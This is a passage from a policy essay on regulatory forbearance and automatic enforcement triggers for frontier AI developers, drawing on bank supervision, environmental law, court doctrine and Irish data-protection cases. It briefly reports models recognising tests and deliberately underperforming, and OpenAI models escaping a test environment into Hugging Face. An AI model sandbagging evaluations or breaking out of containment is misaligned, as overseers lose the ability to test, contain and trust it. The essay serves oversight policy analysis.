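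The bank's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, whose own review, as the Federal Reserve (2023) announced that April, found that supervisors had identified problems without making the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review describes the delays:

- Examiners saw weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022.
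- Staff in Washington let the local team postpone the bank's first ratings under the stricter system for large banks by six months, until August 2022.
- From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals. The shortfall broke a federal regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action, but supervisors and the bank both described it as "operational".
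- Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

The review blamed a culture that sought consensus and ever more evidence, along with a policy shift towards reducing the burden on banks, but found the root cause hard to establish. Another interpretation of the 31 warnings is that supervisors were active enough but focused on paperwork and governance instead of the risk that destroyed the bank. If so, a trigger based on the number of open warnings would have forced action on the wrong problems.

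Capital ratios were also slow to show the danger, as they had been in 2007. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) notes that the bank's parent company had a main capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for its size. The ratio did not reflect most of the fall in the value of the bank's securities.

The bank also showed how a firm can lower its measured risk without reducing the risk itself. After exceeding its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, it changed its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money. This lowered the measured risk, though the bank kept the same assets. The change would have helped the bank avoid a trigger tied to that measure.

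GAO recommended that Congress add triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest-rate risk and poor management. FDIC officials thought this could help banks avoid similar mistakes at low cost, but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for escalating concerns, according to GAO.

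The FDIC has tried a trigger that does not depend on forecasting the next crisis. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement when a serious concern remains unresolved after a full examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. At Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, this rule would have required examiners to consider enforcement in 2019. The FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the bank closed. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to its private dialogues with developers, so that officials could not discuss one shortcoming for years without recording a decision on whether to escalate.

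### The case for discretion

A fixed rule can force a regulator to act when waiting would be better. *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which businesses borrow from banks against collateral. In this model, the best policy is to forbear if a collapse in the collateral's value is sufficiently unlikely, and to close problem banks promptly if it is more likely. To follow that policy, a regulator has to know roughly how likely a collapse is. Thrift regulators misjudged a fairly familiar risk, and an AI regulator would have much less experience to go on.

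The best evidence for discretion comes from an experiment on pollution in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a treatment group of industrial plants, while other plants continued as before. They required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The treatment plants complied only slightly more than the others, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves.

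The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how inspectors chose plants, so the researchers built a model to separate the two effects. They estimated that officials concentrated heavily on suspected polluters. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections of plants that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate depends on the model, which assumes that officials were trying to cut pollution as much as possible, whereas a captured regulator could use the same discretion to avoid inspecting firms it favors.

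Duflo and colleagues studied where inspectors should look, not what they should do about a breach they have already found. Their result is a good argument against making an AI regulator inspect every developer equally often, but it gives much less support to an official who already has the access log showing twenty days and wants to close the file. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so discretion was valuable but far from sufficient.

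Rigid penalty rules can also misdirect effort. If the AI Office had to open a full investigation whenever a document arrived a day late, its small evaluation unit could spend the year on paperwork while a dangerous model went untested. An automatic trigger is therefore most useful where a breach is easy to establish and the required response takes little staff time.

### What could serve as a trigger for AI

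Four candidates already have some basis in AI laws or proposals. The ratings in the table are judgements.

| Event | Measurability | Lag behind the danger | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed filing | High | Unclear, since paperwork may have little to do with risk | Moderate |
| Late incident report | Medium | Long | High |
| Release before an evaluation is finished | High | Short | Moderate |
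| Capability score above a limit | Low to medium | Short in principle | High |

A missed filing is easy to spot, but a developer can meet the deadline with an almost empty document, as some companies reportedly did with their training-data summaries in Europe. A missed filing justifies an automatic demand and a modest daily fine, but it would be a poor reason to take a model off the market.

The deadline for an incident report usually runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer holds the records that show when that was. It can also interpret "incident" narrowly. By the time a report is late, the harm may have happened weeks earlier. A heavy automatic fine could make things worse, because a developer that had just missed the deadline might decide not to report the incident at all. An automatic inquiry into why the report was late would be safer, with the heaviest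 penalties reserved for concealment.

A capability score seems to be the closest equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. A test could show that a model can help build a weapon before anyone uses it that way. But scores depend on who runs the test, what tools the model gets, and how hard the tester tries, and models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform. A low score should therefore not by itself release a developer from a safeguard, though a high score can reasonably trigger further testing.

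Releasing a model before its evaluation has finished is the best candidate for an automatic trigger. The release is public, the evaluator can keep its own log, and the breach occurs before most of the possible harm. Amodei's proposed wait before using a new model to build its successor is also measured in days, but outsiders would find it harder to see when internal use began. A developer can still evade the early-release trigger by calling a new model an update, or by giving the evaluator thirty days with a restricted version. Early release justifies a pause because nobody has finished checking whether the model is dangerous, even though it is not direct evidence of danger.

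### A proposal based on bank capital rules

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the international Basel standards for bank capital to AI systems that developers use internally. Riskier deployments would need larger safety "buffers", such as more testing, more isolation or slower deployment. Three measures would determine the size of the buffers.

The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

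ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. The second measure adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and those with fuller access. A hundred hours by a fully independent tester count as 100 with complete access to the model's internals, but only 20 through an ordinary public interface. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

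Under the ECAR formula, a model in a sealed test environment has an R close to zero, which makes its estimated danger close to zero too. OpenAI believed its models were in such an environment in July 2026, shortly before the models broke into Hugging Face. Mehta partly anticipates this problem by giving very capable models a minimum R, but someone would have to set that minimum high enough to matter.

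Mehta bases the buffers mainly on measures taken over a recent period, because a developer can plan its releases around a single fixed threshold. A dangerous result on a test agreed in advance could still tighten controls immediately. When capabilities advance quickly across the industry, a published index would require the coordinating agency to reconsider the buffers. The agency could choose how to respond but would have to explain its decision publicly. The index is therefore not a fully automatic trigger, which is appropriate because nobody yet trusts it as a measure.

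To limit gaming, Mehta would have developers publish their own figure next to one calculated from standard tables, and let outside auditors check both. Banks face a similar restriction under the latest Basel rules, which prevent a bank from using its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives.

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with banking has limits. A model's capabilities can't be checked against an accounting identity, as a bank's balance sheet can, and no central bank can step in after a failure. The weights for testers' access are placeholders, and the proposal would start as a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies it suggests has the power to enforce it. The proposal also borrows more from the rules on how large a bank's buffer should be than from the 1991 rules on what a regulator must do when the buffer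 runs out, although the 1991 rules are the more useful model for addressing forbearance.

### A trigger for the thirty-day condition

The draft below combines restrictions that bind the developer directly with deadlines for the regulator, as prompt corrective action does. The amounts and time periods are only starting points.

1. A developer may not offer a model outside the company until the evaluator has certified to the regulator that it has had thirty days of the agreed access, unless a published waiver applies. Any further training creates a new model unless a published exemption covers it.
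2. A developer that breaks this rule must stop accepting new users for the model within 24 hours, and may not release another model until the evaluator has certified the missing days. No order is necessary.
3. The regulator must publish a notice of the breach within two working days of learning of it. Within five, it must order the developer to withdraw the model from existing users until the evaluator has finished.
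4. The developer owes $10 million for each missing day. The regulator may increase this sum but not reduce it.
5. If the developer has published the model's weights, it may not release another model for 90 days.
6. Only the head of the agency may suspend the withdrawal order, and only because withdrawal would endanger life or essential services, or because there is good evidence that the evaluator's record is wrong. The head of a separate public body with technical expertise must agree in writing, and both must publish their reasons within 24 hours.
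7. A suspension lapses after fourteen days. The same two officials may renew it once, after which only a court may extend it. A suspension does not cancel the fine.

Suppose the developer releases its model on 1 March, after giving the evaluator only twenty of the required thirty days of access. It must stop taking new users by 2 March, and existing users lose access within about a week. If the evaluator works without interruption, it can certify the missing ten days on 11 March, and the model can return. The developer owes $100 million, twice the $50 million it expected to gain. The fine alone would deter the developer if it expected at least a 50 percent chance of being caught. The chance should be higher than that, because the evaluator can compare a public release with its own log. Deterring a developer with more to gain would take a larger fine, so a legislature might tie the fine to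 revenue.

If a hospital already depends on the model, the two officials can let it keep using the model for up to 28 days while it returns to an older one. They should limit the suspension to that hospital, because its needs don't justify continuing to sell the model to everyone else. The standards for waivers also apply to these suspensions.

An official who wanted to help the developer could still miss the deadlines in paragraph 3. The restrictions in paragraph 2 would apply anyway, and outsiders could see from the release date that the notice was overdue. But a deadline for a regulator achieves little if nobody can make the regulator meet it, as complainants in EU data-protection cases have found.

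## Monitoring the regulator and making it act

Before outsiders can hold a regulator to its duties, they need to know what it did about each breach, and the number of penalties tells them very little. Suppose a regulator imposed two fines last year under the thirty-day condition. With *p* and *q* again standing for the chances of detection and of action, the expected number of fines is the number of breaches × *p* × *q*, so three very different years could each produce two fines:

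| | Breaches | *p* | Known breaches | *q* | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good compliance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor detection | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Forbearance | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

If a regulator knew of or suspected 20 breaches and acted on only two, a log of every such breach and the regulator's response would reveal the forbearance, because 18 entries would show no action. The log would not distinguish good compliance from poor detection, because a regulator with only two breaches to find would have as many entries as one that found two of many. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look for unreported breaches, for instance by checking a random sample of releases against evaluators' access records. Even with a perfect inspection programme, outsiders would still need the log to tell whether officials had acted on what they found.

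Each entry should include the date the report arrived, the duty at issue, the staff's recommendation, the final decision with its reasons, and the name of the official who made it. The recommendation matters because a pattern of overruled staff is among the better evidence of capture. An official who wants to hide a breach may leave it out of the log. To make this harder, evaluators and complainants could send copies of their reports to an outside auditor, who would check that each one had an entry.

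Publishing a log entry immediately could lead a developer to destroy evidence, or could harm a developer that turns out to be innocent. The auditor could therefore see the full log immediately, while the public could see each entry when the case closes or after a year, whichever comes first, unless the auditor agrees to a longer delay.

### Measures and how they mislead

The most obvious way to monitor a regulator is to measure the time from report to decision. If a regulator closes nine trivial cases in a month each and leaves a serious one open for three years, the median time for its closed cases is still one month, so it should also publish the age of its open cases. Fast decisions can be a bad sign too, because a regulator can close cases quickly by not examining them.

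The share of known breaches on which the regulator acted is closer to *q*, but it depends on what counts as action. A regulator could reach 100 percent by sending a warning letter every time, even though notices without fines had no detectable effect on American paper mills. It could also raise the share by discouraging complaints. A sensible regulator that ignores late paperwork and pursues every skipped test may have a low share, so the figure should be broken down by seriousness.

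Counting the waivers a regulator grants and renews would show whether exceptions are becoming routine. But zero waivers may only mean that developers have found they can breach the condition without asking for one. Renewals are more informative, because each one means that a problem that was supposed to be temporary has continued.

All three measures have another weakness in frontier AI, where there are only a few developers. If a regulator knows of four breaches in a year, one decision moves the share by 25 percentage points. Readers would learn more from short descriptions of the four cases than from any average.

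### Auditors, legislators and public reports

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, an investigator inside the agency who can obtain its records. The nuclear regulator's inspector general, for example, criticised the Davis-Besse decision. An inspector general can recommend changes but not order them, and can be removed by a president. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

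The GAO is less exposed because it works for Congress. California has a State Auditor, who can read confidential files and usually starts an audit when a legislative committee requests one. SB 53 does not require anyone to audit how the state enforces it, but the legislature could request such an audit at any time.

Legislators can also question officials or cut an agency's budget, but they need a majority to compel testimony. Those in the minority can do little more than write letters, and they often write to the company instead of the regulator. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions in October 2026. According to their letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models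 properly during tests. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings in an August reply to Casar. The letter shows that legislators can learn a lot from press reports and insiders, but that a company can easily leave things out of its answers when they cannot subpoena it.

SB 53 will soon produce some official information. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), three state bodies must report every year from January 2027:

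- The Office of Emergency Services reports anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.
- The attorney general does the same for whistleblower reports from employees who work on the risk of such incidents.
- The Department of Technology recommends whether to update the law's definitions, such as "frontier model".

None of the three has to report how many breaches the state knew about or what it did about them. The attorney general's report covers only whistleblower reports that his office "reviewed", so an unread one might not appear. If the first report lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing went wrong, developers failed to report incidents, or the incidents fell outside the law's narrow definition. The public cannot easily check, because SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public records law: incident reports,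 whistleblower reports, and developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

California keeps a public list of the reports its agencies owe. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the emergency services office's deadline, 1 January of each year from 2027 to 2038, beside a column for the filing date, so anyone will be able to see whether a report is late. A register of AI breaches could use the same format, with the regulator's deadline for each decision beside the date it decided.

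### Outside evaluators and complaints

An outside evaluator can often establish a breach from its own records, without help from the regulator. But it may want the developer to hire it again, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

Two California laws from September 2026 address the independence of evaluators. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risk. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the assessed company may pay these organisations at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. The software trade group BSA welcomed late amendments that removed a planned state commission on AI safety and provisions for the state to write minimum standards. The organisations must report annually to the agency and the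 legislature on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any company.

The second law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a channel for reporting auditors' misconduct, which the agency can punish by removing an auditor from the registry or referring the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have barred auditors from taking such a job for twelve months after the audit.

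These laws should make audits more trustworthy, but the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The laws would do more to reduce forbearance if auditors also had to report suspected breaches to the regulator, and the regulator had to enter each notice in its log. Companies would object that they would be less open with an auditor who reports to the state. That objection is reasonable for minor problems, so the duty could cover only serious or unrepaired breaches.

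*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three channels for complaints to the EU's AI Office. Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, so a member of the public cannot use it to report that a frontier developer skipped a safety test. A second channel lets companies that build products on another provider's model complain about that provider, but they must give their names and may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. The third lets insiders, such as engineers and contractors, report anonymously and still answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox.

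For frontier models, the Office will depend heavily on insiders. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the Office to dangerous models, although the Commission can decide not to act on these alerts.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees are often the first to know about a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

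The protection has gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it excludes contractors and outside evaluators, that the state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. An employee could therefore take a real risk to report a dangerous model and find that no official had the power or duty to act.

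A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases can be to judge. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, a news site had published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for a leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

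OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

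The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that would make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face hack. He says managers told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year before, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

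OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it thinks the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't check its account. The disappearing messages also make the researchers' account harder to check, although Korbak calls using them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

SB 53 would probably protect some of the researchers' activities but not others. It protects employees who warn a manager about a catastrophic danger if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. It does not protect talking to METR or Greenblatt, since neither is on the statute's list of recipients. If a court found that internal warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to meet the high standard of proof, but these protections would not help the researchers if the court found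 that only the outside conversations mattered.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If that fear spreads, the regulator will hear about fewer breaches, and its log will look like evidence of good compliance. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A legislature could go further and protect employees who answer a designated evaluator's questions through an agreed channel. Developers could still exclude some trade secrets, as Anthropic did when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but kept model architectures off limits.

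### Asking a court to order enforcement

American law makes it difficult to sue a regulator that knows about a breach and does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row had asked the FDA to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, partly because it doubted that it had jurisdiction and partly because it saw no serious danger to public health. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce.

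It gave three main reasons: an agency has to decide how to spend limited resources, and judges are badly placed to second-guess it; an agency that does nothing is not using coercive power against anyone; and prosecutors have traditionally had similar discretion. The first reason is the strongest, since a judge who orders one investigation may unknowingly take resources from a more important one. The second leaves out the people the regulation is meant to protect, who may suffer as much from a regulator's inaction as a company does from its action.

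The presumption has exceptions. A court can review a refusal to enforce if Congress has given the agency guidelines for using its enforcement power. The Court cited a 1975 case about a labour law that required the government to sue over a union election if it found probable cause of a violation. It also left open the possibility of review when an agency's own regulations set guidelines, when the agency refuses only because it wrongly thinks it lacks jurisdiction, or when its policy is so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its responsibilities. As an example of abdication, the Court cited *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which a federal appeals court had ordered education officials to act against states that still ran segregated colleges. A quiet failure to pursue three early AI releases would fall far short of abdication.

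Bhagwat (1996), in *Three-Branch Monte*, argued that *Chaney* rests on a false distinction between law and enforcement. An agency can change policy through a pattern of non-enforcement almost as easily as by writing a rule, but courts review only the rule, which gives agencies a reason to choose non-enforcement. Bhagwat accepted that judges could not examine every dropped case. He proposed requiring agencies to state, defend and follow consistent enforcement policies, with plenty of freedom over the details. By then, lower courts had begun to narrow *Chaney*, for instance by continuing to review refusals to make new rules.

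Courts are more willing to review a general policy that an agency announces, as they did with the FDA's postponement of its e-cigarette rules. The law professor Urska Velikonja points out that this favours well-connected industries. An agency has to announce a policy publicly if it affects millions of people, but it can inform a few companies privately. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator could change its policy with a few phone calls. Velikonja wants agencies to give public reasons for large declines in enforcement so that journalists and legislators can compare those reasons with the record, but does not think courts should review every such decline.

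Even when a statute orders an agency to act, the courts may not enforce that order. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest first, arguing that the law said officials "shall" arrest certain people. The states could show that they spent more on prisons and services as a result of the guidelines. The Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to one, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Five of those eight justices reasoned that federal courts do not normally hear complaints that the government should arrest or prosecute someone else. They allowed for possible exceptions, such as when the government completely abandons enforcement or when Congress expressly authorizes people with a real injury to sue.

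If an automatic trigger in a federal AI law says only that the regulator "must" order a withdrawal within five days, nobody might be able to enforce the deadline. The law should also name who can sue, such as the evaluator or a competitor that kept to the thirty days, though each would still need a concrete injury to sue in federal court. Judges are more comfortable ordering a definite step, such as publishing a notice, than telling an agency how hard to pursue a case.

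State courts have their own rules on who can sue, and California's courts sometimes let a citizen with no personal injury ask for an order making officials perform a clear public duty. Such a case might succeed if the emergency services office failed to produce its annual SB 53 report. A demand that the attorney general sue OpenAI would almost certainly fail, because SB 53 lets him decide whether to sue.

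The European Commission has wide discretion too. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not force the Commission to take a member state to court. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" fine a provider but does not have to. A business with a formal right to complain about its model supplier might at least be able to demand a reasoned answer, as complainants can in EU competition cases, but no court has yet decided whether the same applies under the AI Act.

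### Citizen suits

A citizen suit avoids most of these problems because the plaintiff sues the company instead of the regulator. Congress first allowed these suits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and later added them to most major environmental laws. Under the Clean Water Act, a plaintiff gives 60 days' notice and may then sue a polluter over a continuing violation, unless the government is already "diligently" prosecuting it. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury, but the polluter may have to pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

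*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows why the word "diligently" matters. Laidlaw ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina that repeatedly released too much mercury into a river. After environmental groups gave notice, the company asked the state regulator to sue it, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could file. The trial judge found that this was not diligent prosecution, let the groups' own suit continue and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800. The Supreme Court held that the groups had standing because local people had reasonably stopped fishing and swimming in the river, even though nobody had proved damage to the environment.

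SB 53 gives the public no right to sue, so the Midas Project could publish its allegations against OpenAI but not take them to court under that law. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but not over the safety breach they reported. Someone who lost money because of a breach might sue under California's general unfair-competition law, but could at most recover the money and obtain a court order.

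Allowing citizen suits would have drawbacks. Private plaintiffs can pick easy cases over important ones, and some may sue mainly to collect legal fees. A lawsuit could also interfere with a careful investigation or expose security details. These problems are smallest when a breach can be established by simple counting, so a legislature might allow suits over a failure to give evaluators the required days of access, but not over whether a developer managed catastrophic risk well enough. Plaintiffs in federal court would still have to show an injury, so rival developers would find it easier to sue than members of the public would, as with challenges to waivers.

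### Data protection in Ireland

Ireland's long record of regulating technology companies provides a test of these ideas. Since May 2018, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the national authority where a company has its main EU base has generally led cross-border cases against it. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases against them for the whole EU. The companies also bring Ireland a lot of jobs and tax revenue.

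In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to the DPC remained unresolved. The DPC's own statistics showed that by the end of that year it had concluded 65 percent of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority. The figures differ because the campaigners counted draft decisions, which the DPC had to send to other authorities before ruling against a company, while the DPC counted every complaint it had closed, including many it had settled between the company and the complainant. Both figures could be accurate, but a settlement over one person's data may leave the company's general practice unchanged.

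The DPC can also point to its fines. By January 2025 they came to €3.5 billion, more than four times the total of any other EU country's regulator. This makes it hard to argue that the DPC never punishes large companies. But it did not choose the size of some of those fines freely. When other national authorities object to a draft, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, can overrule it:

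| Case | Fine in the DPC's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta's data transfers to the US, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

Like the American banks with two supervisors, these companies had several regulators looking at the same conduct, and the DPC was the most lenient by a wide margin. But the table exaggerates the difference, because the Board steps in only when authorities disagree, and the other regulators accepted DPC drafts in other cases without a dispute. The gap also does not prove capture, since the DPC may have sincerely read the law differently, been cautious about appeals, or wanted to protect the Irish economy.

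In 2013, before the GDPR, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems filed the complaint about Facebook's data transfers that led to the €1.2 billion fine. The case went twice to the EU's Court of Justice, which added several years. Schrems also sued the DPC over the delay. The regulator settled in January 2021 by promising to decide his complaint swiftly, but the decision came more than two years later. Complainants' right under the GDPR to sue a slow regulator therefore helped him less than one might expect.

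The campaign group also complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, that the European Commission was not monitoring Ireland properly. She could investigate the Commission but not the Irish regulator, the DPC. Her inquiry revealed in 2022 that the Commission already received an overview of the DPC's large cases every two months. She suggested that the overviews include specific details, and in January 2023 the Commission agreed to ask every national authority for the company's name, the subject, the steps taken and their dates for each large cross-border investigation. An AI regulator should keep a similar log, but not a confidential one. The Commission agreed to keep the overviews confidential, so the public still has to trust it to notice a stalled case and act.

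Other authorities have proved more effective than the courts or the Ombudsman at changing the DPC's decisions. In January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the Board can order the DPC to widen an investigation. Providers of general-purpose AI models have no equivalent second regulator in the EU, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise them.

The EU has also adopted deadlines. A regulation that applies from April 2027 gives data protection authorities 15 months for most cross-border investigations, with up to 12 more for the most complex. Complaints about Facebook's and Instagram's advertising took about 55 months, roughly twice the new maximum. Schrems's organisation, noyb, considers the deadlines too long and the procedure too complicated. Missing a deadline also doesn't automatically decide the case, so a complainant may still have to go to court.

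A 15-month deadline would be almost useless for the thirty-day condition, because a developer could replace the model several times before the regulator decided. A better rule would give the regulator a few weeks to issue a decision with reasons. If the regulator missed that deadline, the evaluator could ask a court directly to halt the release until the evaluator had completed the missing days.
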